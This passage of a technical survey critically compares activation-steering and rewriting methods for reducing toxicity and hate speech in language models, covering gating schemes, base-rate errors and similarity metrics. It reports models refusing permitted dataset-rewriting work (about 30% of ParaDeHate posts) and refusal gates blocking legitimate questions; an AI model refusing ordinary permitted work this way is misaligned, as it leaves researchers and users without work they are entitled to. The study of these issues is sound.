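A γ of 0 means no alignment with u, and 1 means complete alignment. At γ = 0.7, the component perpendicular to u, which holds the activation's other content, has a length of √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71 times r. If the activation was nearly perpendicular to u before steering, this component shrinks by about 29%.

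Aparin and Gaintseva compared the spherical method with adding just enough of u at each token to reach the same γ, without restoring the length. Adding u leaves the activation's other content at full size and makes the activation about 1.4 times as long. Both methods point the activation in the same direction, but adding u harmed perplexity and MMLU much less at high γ. The researchers then varied only the length in the spherical method. At a γ of 0.7, making the steered activation 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the effects on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity each changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

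They suggest that a strong concept crowds out other information when the activation's length is fixed. That can't be quite right as stated, because lengthening the whole activation doesn't change the proportions inside it. The blocks of these models also rescale their input to a standard length before using it. Length can therefore matter only by changing how large the steered activation is relative to what later blocks add to it, which the experiments did not measure.

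The practical finding doesn't depend on the explanation, but it has limits. The researchers steered at one layer per model and tried only four lengths. At a γ of 0.7, the longest worked best, so a still longer one might do better. Extra length also didn't help every method. When they used a single α for all tokens, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

### One vector, four behaviours

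All these experiments treat strength as controlling the size of a single effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, measures success by "steerability", the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's preference for the target answer as a function of strength.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model to a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third. The results contradict the common ideas that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

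One objection is that Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, and there is no reason to expect the same of a difference of means between toxic and harmless texts. Hewitt replies that he sees averages of activations and SAE directions as no more natural than optimised vectors, and that optimised vectors often steer better while keeping the text readable. He does not claim that every direction behaves like his, and he allows that some may be truly linear.

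The experiments on toxicity suggest that adjusting steering strength often works over a limited range. Racist agreement in Llama 2 followed a smooth curve, and toxicity in GPT-2 and Gemma fell as constant steering grew stronger. Adding up the split features in Gemma also worked. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) finds that steering is more effective when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. Neither these findings nor the quadratic argument, which holds only near zero, guarantees that a vector has the same effect at strength 3 as at strength 1.

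A fitted slope can hide how a vector's effect changes with strength. If a vector changes a preference score by 2, −1, −1 and 2 at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fitted line is flat and the vector looks useless, even though it raises the score at strengths 1 and 4. An operator who tests a vector at strength 1 and deploys it at 2 assumes that the effect carries over, which was not true of Hewitt's vector. Operators therefore need to check what the model writes at each strength.

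## Experiments that steer only when toxicity is detected

Steering every text alike damages harmless text in order to clean up toxic text. Conditional steering avoids some of that damage by putting a test, which researchers call a gate, in front of the steering vector. With g(h) for the result of the test, between 0 and 1:

h' = h − g(h)αv

When g is 0, the activation passes through unchanged, and when g is 1, it is steered at full strength. The coarsest gates run once per prompt, while finer ones run at every token and layer or even for each neuron. The per-input and per-token rules that Goyal and colleagues tested are also gates, and they use an SAE feature to determine whether to steer.

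### One decision per prompt

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced, makes a yes-or-no decision. It was meant for chat models that should refuse some requests and answer the rest, so it needs two vectors. One produces refusals. The other, the condition vector c, comes from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts:

if cos(h, c) > θ, add the refusal vector; otherwise change nothing

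The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the inequality. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the official code, runs the check only while the model reads the prompt, so a polite prompt that leads to a hateful continuation gets no steering.

A false trigger in this design replaces the whole answer with a refusal, so a student who asks why propagandists compared refugees to parasites might learn nothing. *PatchBench* (2026) computes the condition vector from all the tokens of its training prompts, so a quoted slur may count towards a match much as a sincere one does. The 2024 paper suggests splitting "harmful" into narrower conditions such as "social stereotypes", but that alone would not separate a question about stereotypes from a request to write some.

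### A strength for every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic-regression probe at each steered layer and uses its output, a probability, as the gate. A token that the probe rates as 20% likely to come from toxic text gets 20% of the push. The gate works with any steering method T, because it only mixes the original activation with the steered one:

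h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

The researchers had no toxicity labels for single tokens, so they trained the probes on activations averaged over each sentence, using just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. They tested the method on a different set of prompts designed to provoke toxic output. The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. Arrows run from the result with plain steering to the result with the DSAS gate added. MERA and AlphaSteer are also conditional methods. MERA shifts an activation only as far as a probe requires, while AlphaSteer learns a transformation that should leave harmless activations unchanged.

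| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

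The DSAS gate helped in all nine comparisons, but it did not consistently beat other conditional methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST beat two of the three DSAS combinations. On Gemma, CAST did much worse than contrastive activation addition without a gate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues explain that a restrictive gate seldom applies the steering vector, and a stronger vector cannot help when it isn't applied.

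CAST's tuning scores did not predict this. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are toxic with the share of toxic prompts that the gate flags. Gemma's was 72.8%, almost the same as the 72.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where CAST more than halved toxicity. If half the tuning prompts were toxic, a gate that flagged every prompt would score 66.7%, only about six points lower.

The DSAS probes correctly classified 76% to 80% of 600 new comments, half of them toxic. As a control, the researchers added noise to the training activations of the smaller Qwen model until the probes learned nothing. The gate then stayed near 0.5 for every token, and the trade-off curve fell back to that of plain steering. The gain in that model therefore depends on detection, not merely on weaker steering.

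They also compared the gate's ratings with the words that people had marked as toxic in 2,000 online posts. Given one toxic and one harmless token from toxic posts, the gate rated the toxic one higher 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate therefore favours toxic words, but not reliably. In the post about the council, it could easily respond more to "refugee" than to "parasites".

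### Moving only what crosses a boundary

DSAS gives every token at least a small push. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave tokens on the right side of a boundary exactly as they are. Their Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the others to a fixed target. Written for a direction u that points towards toxicity, with boundary m and target s, the rule is

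if h·u > m, then h' = h − (h·u − s)u; otherwise h' = h

Suppose harmless texts average 1 along u, toxic texts average 6, the boundary is 3.5 and the target is 1. A token at 3.4 stays there, while one at 3.6 moves to 1. A variant, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, instead reflects tokens above the boundary across it, so a token at 6 still moves to 1, but one at 3.6 moves only to 3.4.

The main experiments concern dishonesty and dismissiveness. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts and steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Plain steering and both boundary methods worked, but plain steering lowered scores on all three benchmarks of general ability. Steer-to-Target-Projection preserved those scores except in the honesty experiments on Llama, where it lowered them.

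The failure on Llama is relevant to hate speech because the gate moved tokens that had nothing to do with dishonesty. The researchers had drawn the boundary between honest and dishonest answers, but the tokens of ordinary benchmark questions lay near it or on the dishonest side. The mirror version preserved ability best, probably because it barely moves a token that has only just crossed the boundary. This smaller push also improved honesty less, raising Llama's score on an honesty benchmark from 53.6% to 75.5%, compared with 81.2% for the target version.

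A boundary between attacks on refugees and texts on other subjects could fail in the same way as a steering vector built from mismatched neutral texts, and classify a news report about an attack as toxic.

### Choosing neurons

Once any of these gates opens, the push changes every neuron, meaning every number in the activation. *GAPS* adds a step to CAST or DSAS that chooses which neurons to change. A preliminary test keeps only neurons whose values clearly differ between toxic and harmless text, with an AUROC more than seven standard deviations from the 0.5 expected by chance.

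Then, at every step of generation, a second test asks whether a neuron's current value a looks more like toxic or harmless text. It models each kind of text as a bell curve with its own mean and spread:

p(toxic | a) = N_toxic(a) / [N_toxic(a) + N_harmless(a)]

N is the height of the curve at a, and the method steers the neuron only when the resulting probability exceeds one half. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on toxic text and 1 on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. At a value of 2.5, the heights are in the ratio 0.88 to 0.32, so the probability is 73% and the method steers the neuron. It does not steer the neuron at values below 2, the midpoint between the two means.

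The researchers steered one layer of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B and sampled ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts. They used the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS comparison, but measured MMLU by the average probability of the correct answer:

| Method | Gemma: toxic | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: MMLU | Qwen: toxic | Qwen: perplexity | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
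| No steering | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 | 3.56% | 14.00 | 0.550 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 | 2.12% | 14.02 | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

In the best result, 24 of 5,000 continuations (0.48%) were toxic, compared with 176 for DSAS alone, a cut of 86%. In the other three comparisons, GAPS cut toxicity by 40% to 43%, which is a better guide to what it would do in a new model. The researchers tuned the seven-standard-deviation threshold on the setting that produced the 0.48%, but this explains little of the difference between the 86% cut and the smaller ones, because the other thresholds they tried gave 0.40% to 0.70%.

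Most of the improvement came from the bell-curve test. With DSAS and without the preliminary test, it reached 1.26% on Gemma and 1.86% on Qwen, where adding the preliminary test made the result worse. Checking which neurons looked toxic at that moment was more useful than knowing which ones can carry toxicity.

### Steering tokens at random

A method with no toxicity test at all makes a good contrast. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steer each token with probability p, whatever it says:

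h' = h − mαv, where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Bernoulli sparse steering uses a Bernoulli variable to choose at random which tokens to steer. The steering vector combines sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that are more active on toxic text than on matched neutral text. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

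Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering every token is largely unnecessary. But their main comparison holds the strength fixed, so steering fewer tokens also means less steering overall. If full steering had already removed nearly all the toxicity it could, steering every token at half strength might have worked just as well. It might also do less damage. If the damage to each token grows with the square of the strength, steering half the tokens at full strength α causes average damage of 0.5α², while steering all of them at half strength causes 0.25α². A control that steers every token at half strength would settle the question.

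The experiment still shows that a random gate can lower perplexity at nearly the same toxicity. This result does not prove that a gate detects toxic text, so the noise control in the DSAS experiments is more informative than the trade-off curve alone.

### Quality at equal toxicity

The tables for DSAS and GAPS fix a limit on damage and compare toxicity. For the opposite comparison, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues provide some matched pairs. They ran plain steering at strength 1 and DSAS at strength 2 in several parts of each model, and some of the results had almost the same toxicity. Arrows again run from plain steering to DSAS:

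| Model, method and place | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive activation addition, after the feed-forward block | 6.63% → 6.42% | 17.24 → 14.38 | 55.6 → 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ITI, after the feed-forward block | 8.66% → 8.29% | 17.57 → 14.62 | 53.6 → 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LinEAS, feed-forward output | 18.62% → 18.37% | 14.30 → 15.08 | 60.7 → 60.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS, after the feed-forward block | 5.24% → 5.18% | 15.08 → 14.95 | 52.4 → 52.7 |
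| Gemma-2-2B, ITI, feed-forward output | 1.24% → 1.48% | 34.08 → 27.33 | 46.3 → 45.1 |

Without steering, Qwen has a perplexity of 13.65 and an MMLU score of 60.8. Gates help most where plain steering does a lot of damage. In the top two rows, the gate undoes more than three-quarters of the damage to both measures. In the other rows, either plain steering does little damage or the gate improves one measure and worsens the other.

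*GAPS* compares whole curves and finds that CAST and DSAS have lower perplexity than plain steering at equal toxicity on both models. Also choosing which neurons to steer lowers perplexity further or leaves it the same. The benefit on MMLU is clear only on Gemma-3, while on Qwen-3 all methods score about the same over most of the range.

The most consistent finding is that steering with a gate works better than steering without one, with support from five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It is still unclear which gate is best, since DSAS did slightly better than CAST on Gemma-3 but worse on Qwen-3.

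Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are also the easiest texts to distinguish from abuse. A gate that turned steering on at every mention of refugees would leave nearly all of these texts unchanged, so it could have an excellent trade-off curve and still interfere with every news report about refugees.

### When most of the steered text is legitimate

A gate protects legitimate speech only if it can tell that speech from hate, and high accuracy is not enough when hate is rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about refugees, of which 10 would be hateful. The gate flags 95% of the hateful texts and 5% of the legitimate ones:

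hateful texts steered: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

legitimate texts steered: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

share of steered texts that are legitimate: 49.5 / 59 ≈ 84%

The share depends heavily on how common hate is and on the rate of false triggers:

| Hateful texts per 1,000 | Hateful texts flagged | Legitimate texts flagged | Legitimate share of steered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 51% |
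| 10 | 80% | 20% | 96% |
| 500 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The 80% row corresponds to the most accurate DSAS probes, assuming their errors were split evenly between toxic and harmless text. The last row resembles a typical test set, with equal amounts of each, and there the same gate looks almost faultless.

Plain steering would alter all 990 legitimate texts. A gate would leave about 940 of them alone, even if 84% of the texts it steers are legitimate. But the other 50 may be steered more strongly than under plain steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that DSAS works better at strengths above 1, and estimated the right value for Gemma-2-2B at about 2.8. If damage grows with the square of the strength, doubling the strength quadruples the damage to each steered text. Counting the damage to one text under plain steering as one unit, the total would be 4 × 49.5 = 198 units instead of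 990, which is 80% less, but all of it would fall on about 50 texts.

The few legitimate texts that the gate flags are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 90 of the 990 legitimate texts quote abuse to report or oppose it. If the gate flags 35% of these and 2% of the other 900, it steers 31.5 + 18 = 49.5 texts. The overall rate is still 5%, but steering has altered more than a third of the texts that report or oppose abuse.

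Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but lets more hate through. The bell-curve test in GAPS treats toxic and harmless text as equally likely, and the paper notes that an operator who expects mostly harmless text could assume a lower share of toxic text. For the neuron with averages of 3 and 1, assuming that 1% of text is toxic raises the threshold from 2 to about 4.3. The gate would then leave that neuron alone about 90% of the time even on toxic text. Only a test that better separates the two kinds of text can reduce both errors.

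A low false-positive rate per token can also produce a high rate per text. If each token in legitimate text had an independent 5% chance of triggering a gate, a 200-token text would be steered unnecessarily ten times on average, and almost every such text would be steered at least once. Real errors probably cluster around particular words, so fewer texts would be affected, but each of those would be steered more often.

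Neither the toxicity experiments with DSAS nor those in *GAPS* report how often the gate opens on legitimate text that mentions targeted groups. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give accuracy for their own gate and F1 for CAST, both measured on toxic and harmless text in general. The trouble Herbster and colleagues had with ordinary questions on Llama is a documented case of false triggers, but for honesty. Bernoulli steering has no false triggers in this sense, since it pushes the same share of tokens in every text, legitimate or not. Eshraghi and colleagues do warn that toxicity classifiers are biased against text with identity terms, a bias that a gate could pick up from its training labels. (How much steering harms legitimate speech once a gate opens is a separate measurement.)

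One of the DSAS experiments shows how easily a gate can become a topic detector. The researchers used bananas as a stand-in for toxicity to avoid printing offensive text. They trained the gate on 32 sentences about bananas and 32 similar sentences about other things, such as cats and smartphones. The gate worked as intended. A story about an old man in a forest stayed nearly unchanged, while a monkey's bananas became cheese or apples, depending on the steering method. But every mention of bananas counted as unwanted, so the training didn't teach the gate to distinguish good sentences about bananas from bad ones. The harmless sentences used to train a gate against hate need to match the hateful ones in topic, as they do for a steering vector, so they should include news reports, complaints about policy and refugees' own accounts of abuse.

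## Experiments with a source text: rewriting and summarising

When a model summarises or rewrites a source text, evaluators can check whether steering changed the meaning. For example, a summary that changes the number of families a council housed from forty to fourteen is wrong, even if it is fluent and harmless.

Summarising is a good test of whether steering makes a model invent or distort facts, because a summary should keep the source's main claims but may drop the rest. Rewriting also shows what steering loses, because a rewrite should keep everything except the toxicity. Researchers have tested steering vectors thoroughly in summarising, but most of what they know about fidelity in rewriting comes from other methods.

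### Steering thirteen models as they summarise

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset in one sentence, news articles from NEWTS in three sentences, and long scientific papers from arXiv in ten. Most settings used 250 texts.

The researchers built steering vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Each vector was a difference of means over 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property. They added the vector at middle-to-late layers, at strengths from −5 to 5, so a negative strength on the toxicity vector subtracts it.

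The researchers measured the property being steered with classifiers, word lists and topic models. They measured fluency by perplexity and the share of distinct word pairs, which falls when a text repeats itself. For content, they compared each summary with a reference summary from the dataset, using BERTScore and ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases.

Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability as intended. Subtracting the toxicity vector had no measurable effect because the summaries already contained almost no toxicity. The experiment therefore can't show how well steering reduces toxicity in summaries of hateful text. Testing that would require hateful sources, such as comment threads under news about refugees.

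Adding the toxicity vector had little effect below a strength of about 2. Above that, the models often repeated toxic words in a loop instead of writing toxic summaries. Braun and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to safety training, which the vector overcomes only by pushing activations out of their normal range.

These results show the loss of quality from steering more clearly than the benefit. Steering at strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially lowered the quality of summaries in all the models, although it fell less in larger models. An operator who subtracted a strong toxicity vector while a model summarised ordinary news would make the summaries worse without any benefit. In Llama 3 8B, quality fell sharply once the toxicity vector's strength passed 1, while with the sentiment vector it was stable between −1.5 and 1.5. But the worst failures with the toxicity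 vector came from adding toxicity, so they may overstate how much removing it lowers quality.

### Invented facts before broken text

As steering strength increased, the summaries first began to include made-up facts that suited the steering direction. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source, and steering towards negative sentiment added unhappy ones. Sentiment steering led to made-up facts much more often than readability steering did. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repetition.

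The order matters because the usual measures detect repetition more easily than invention. An invented event can be fluent and may barely change the overlap with a reference. If a 60-word summary says that the council "approved" a plan it had "rejected", the other 59 words are still right. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that automatic measures cannot fully capture such subtle inventions.

Toxicity steering may carry a similar risk because it can also change sentiment. In Qwen 3 32B, adding the toxicity vector made summaries more negative, though the sentiment vector had no significant effect on toxicity. If subtracting the toxicity vector has the opposite effect on sentiment, it would make summaries more positive. A summary of a refugee family's complaint about mould in its flat might then be milder than the original.

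### Prompting, steering and both together

A summariser can also simply be asked for a different tone. Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property. These are average scores for their Llama model with 1 billion parameters on news articles:

| Method | Topic | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
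| Steering, strength −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Discouraging prompt | 0.13 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as prompting, though it was slightly worse at making summaries positive. It clearly beat prompting only at strength 2, where quality was already at risk. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting had almost no effect on quality at any model size.

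Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment as far as a strength of about 1.5 without one. The prompt therefore reduces the steering needed, and if damage grows with the square of the strength, a third of the strength does a ninth of the damage. But when the researchers steered a Qwen model towards a topic at strengths above 1, adding the prompt made the summaries match the references even less than steering alone did.

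They also tried a gate that skipped any token whose activation was already further towards the target than the average training example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the property.

These experiments don't show that a summariser needs steering to avoid repeating insults. The obvious alternative is to instruct the model to report the argument without the abuse, and judging by the results for the other properties, this would reduce quality less.

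### Three scores for a rewrite

Text detoxification is the task of removing toxicity from a sentence, and researchers usually score it in three ways. Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic. Content preservation is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the rewrite. Fluency is either perplexity or the share of rewrites that a grammar classifier accepts.

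No single score is enough, since an unchanged copy of the source gets perfect content preservation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, therefore use a joint score. For each sentence they multiply the three values, with style and fluency counting as 0 or 1, and then average over all sentences:

J = average of (non-toxic × similarity × fluent)

A harmless, fluent rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8. A rewrite that is still toxic scores 0, as does a refusal.

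*Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes older style-transfer systems, which generate a new sentence under the guidance of a classifier, as generally good at removing toxicity but poor at keeping the rest of the meaning. The other older approach, editing single words, keeps more of the wording but often leaves toxicity behind.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of sentence pairs, then trained it further by rewarding outputs that were non-toxic and similar to the source. On ParaDetox, the model's rewrites scored 82.4 out of 100 for similarity, while human rewrites scored 77.3. They conclude that the model preserves meaning better than people do.

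That conclusion is doubtful because this similarity score, like BERTScore, is higher when the insult is kept. The training reward also used a similarity score much like the one in the evaluation, so the model was in effect trained to raise it. An earlier system, YOPO, scored even higher, at 89.4, but more of its output was toxic.

### Switching off neurons during rewriting

CausalDetox built its steering vectors from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, but its researchers scored continuations rather than rewrites. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, changed activations while a model rewrote a source text. They ran toxic and neutral sentences through Llama 3 8B and listed the most active feed-forward neurons for each type. During rewriting, they set the neurons that appeared only on the toxic list to zero and left on those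 that appeared on both lists.

In tests on formality and politeness, switching off neurons made the text less fluent. Lai and colleagues therefore added a correction at the output. It compares the final layer's word probabilities with those of another late layer and adjusts words whose probability changes abruptly between the two.

On ParaDetox, the full method raised the share of rewrites that a classifier judged neutral from 47.7% to 55.4%. Switching off neurons without the correction gave 52.6%, and the correction alone gave 46.8%, so the gain depends on switching off the neurons. Similarity to the source rose from 73.5 to 75.9 out of 100, and perplexity fell from 114 to 86.

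These results show no trade-off between removing toxicity and keeping meaning, but the starting point was poor because unsteered Llama often returned the input word for word. Even with the neurons off, the classifier still labelled nearly half of the rewrites toxic. The method reduced copying, so copying does not explain the small gain in similarity.

### Hate speech with a paraphrase

ParaDetox consists mostly of rude sentences. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built ParaDeHate, a similar collection for hate speech. They took 11,905 hateful posts from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one, then judge whether the rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic.

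The model refused to rewrite 4,103 posts. A second prompt produced rewrites for 474 of them, leaving 3,629, or 30% of the posts, without one. The finished dataset, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs. If the model mostly refused the worst posts, the dataset leaves out many of the cases where keeping the meaning is hardest.

In the published counts, subtracting the refusals and adding back the recovered posts gives exactly 8,276, so either every rewrite passed the checks on meaning and toxicity or the counts omit a step. The checks were also not independent, because the same model wrote and judged the rewrites. The researchers compared its verdicts on meaning with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.70 and found only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

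They then compared rewriting methods on the hateful posts, including the neuron method from Lai and colleagues. BART is a small language model that they fine-tuned on ParaDeHate:

| Method | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy of the post | 31% | 1.00 | 47% |
| Deleting toxic words | 65% | 0.96 | 39% |
| Neuron method, Llama 3 | 62% | 0.42 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned BART | 95% | 0.78 | 71% |
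| GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 98% | 0.74 | 76% |

Switching off neurons removed slightly less toxicity than deleting words and kept far less of the meaning. On ParaDetox, switching off neurons had a similarity of about 0.76 with the same embedding model, so the method seems to transfer badly from rude text to hate speech.

The table does not show how much of this failure comes from the neurons, because it has no row for Llama 3 without the intervention. A chat model that refuses to rewrite a hateful post also produces fluent text with little similarity to the source. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a newer Llama model refused 213 of 671 ParaDetox sentences even after seeing five examples.

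In the row for unchanged copies, the classifier labelled 31% of the hateful posts non-toxic, so the scores in the other rows may be too high. BART's 95%, for example, may include rewrites that are still hateful in language the classifier misses.

These two studies test neurons. Steering vectors, the more common method, have no comparable result here on the rewriting of hateful posts.

### Rewriting a corpus word by word

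Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a hate speech dataset so that other models could train on the cleaned version. Their system, HSPD, leaves activations alone and changes the scores of the next token. It starts with a prompt that asks a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite a post without its toxicity. Alongside it runs a smaller model that the researchers trained on the hateful posts. At each step, HSPD finds the tokens that the hateful model favours much more than the rewriting model does, and lowers their scores:

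s' = s − αm|t|

Here s is a token's score in the rewriting model and t its score in the hateful model. The value of m is 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for the rest, and α grows with the disagreement between the two models. The system then samples several rewrites and keeps the one with the best mix of low toxicity and high similarity:

rank = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ)similarity

To measure the effect, the researchers trained GPT2-XL on each version of the rewritten text and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. Before this training, 54% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation:

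| How the posts were rewritten | Similarity to the posts | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.845 | 48% |
| Prompt and ranking | 0.866 | 48% |
| Prompt and lowered scores | 0.847 | 26% |
| All three | 0.869 | 28% |

In the main experiment, the full system reduced the figure to 18%, but GPT2-XL's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 and the variety of word pairs fell by half.

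Lowering the scores of hateful tokens nearly halved toxicity, while similarity hardly changed. This could mean that the tokens added little meaning besides hate, or that the similarity score didn't reflect the meaning lost with them. Only readers could tell which, and Shao and colleagues relied mainly on automatic measures. They acknowledge that strong detoxification can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity.

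### What readers found behind a score of 0.92

In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) did ask readers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 10,500 harmful Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects, producing 84,000 rewrites. Similarity to the source averaged between 0.92 and 0.93, and no rewrite scored below 0.75.

Three native speakers checked 2,400 of the rewrites. They judged that 86% to 93% kept the meaning and 12% to 25% added something new, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. Up to one rewrite in seven therefore changed the meaning, despite a similarity of 0.92.

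For Modern Standard Arabic, the similarity scores ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-5's rewrites had a higher average similarity than Gemini's (0.924 compared with 0.919), but readers found the meaning intact in only 86.3% of GPT-5's rewrites, compared with 92.6% of Gemini's.

El-Haj argues that the added content generally supplements the meaning without changing it. The ratings partly support this. For GPT-5's rewrites in Gulf Arabic, the readers accepted the meaning of 91.6% and found new content in 24.8%, so at least 16% must have both kept the meaning and added to it. An addition may be harmless in a suggestion that the writer can reject, but in a summary or a quotation it attributes to the writer something they never said.

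In one of El-Haj's examples, the post calls somebody a dog and a pig, and the rewrite tells the person that they are behaving unacceptably. El-Haj counts this as keeping the criticism, but the original makes no claim about behaviour. The rewrite adds one because removing the insults would leave nothing to say.

### The same words with the opposite stance

Similarity scores are at their weakest when a rewrite keeps the vocabulary and reverses the opinion. The simplest such score represents each sentence by its word counts and takes the cosine between them. Compare "The council should not have housed the families" with two rewrites:

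| Rewrite | Stance | Similarity by word counts |
|---|---|---|
| The council should have housed the families. | reversed | 0.95 |
| Letting those families move in was the wrong decision. | kept | 0.32 |

Deleting "not" changes one word of eight, while the faithful paraphrase shares only "the" and "families" with the source. Modern embeddings use context and would narrow this gap, but they also give higher similarity scores to texts that share a topic and vocabulary.

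Results from Lai and colleagues suggest that the similarity score still hardly distinguishes rewrites that reverse the writer's opinion from rewrites that should preserve it. Besides detoxifying sentences, they had the model turn positive reviews into negative ones. A classifier judged that 78% of the rewritten reviews had changed sentiment, yet their average similarity to the originals was 75.3, close to the 75.9 for the detoxified sentences.

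A similarity score can also penalise a good rewrite. Lai and colleagues give "Sorry about that" and a formal apology for the inconvenience as a matching pair, but their similarity is only 0.447. In another of their examples, "open the window" becomes a polite question about whether the speaker may open it, which gets the tone right but changes who opens the window.

Because of this blind spot, a ranking rule like the one in HSPD can rank a rewrite that reverses the source's stance above one that keeps it. Suppose one rewrite of a complaint keeps its stance and has a toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.85, while another reverses the stance and has a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.84. With λ at 0.5, the faithful rewrite scores 0.825 and the reversed one 0.91. Classifiers often score criticism as more toxic than praise, so the rule would tend to select praise.

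El-Haj warns that a rewrite with a high cosine similarity to the source can still lose its sarcasm, target or subtle stance. A more direct check is to write questions about the source, such as who did what and whether the writer approves, and see whether someone who has read only the rewrite gives the same answers.

### A criticism of the Church that became an insult

Yu and colleagues publish a prompt with five worked examples for models not trained in detoxification. In one example, the source sentence accuses the Catholic Church of being more welcoming to an "unrepentant, serial rapist" than to a married gay person. The answer given is "The church is full of unrighteous people".

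The rewrite is short, fluent and free of crude words, but it keeps little of the source's content. The source compares how a particular church treats a rapist and a gay person. The rewrite drops the comparison and both people, and no longer specifies the church. It is still hostile, but toward the character of the church's members rather than the church's conduct.

By the definition used here, that change moves the text closer to hate speech. Accusing a church of double standards does not demean anyone for being Catholic, but calling its people unrighteous comes closer to doing so. A reader might even take "unrighteous" to include gay Catholics, which would turn a defence of them into an attack.

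A faithful version is easy to write: "The Catholic Church is more willing to accept a repeat rapist who shows no remorse than a gay person who has married." This is still a harsh accusation, and it may be unfair. That is for readers to judge, and they can only do so if the rewrite includes the accusation.

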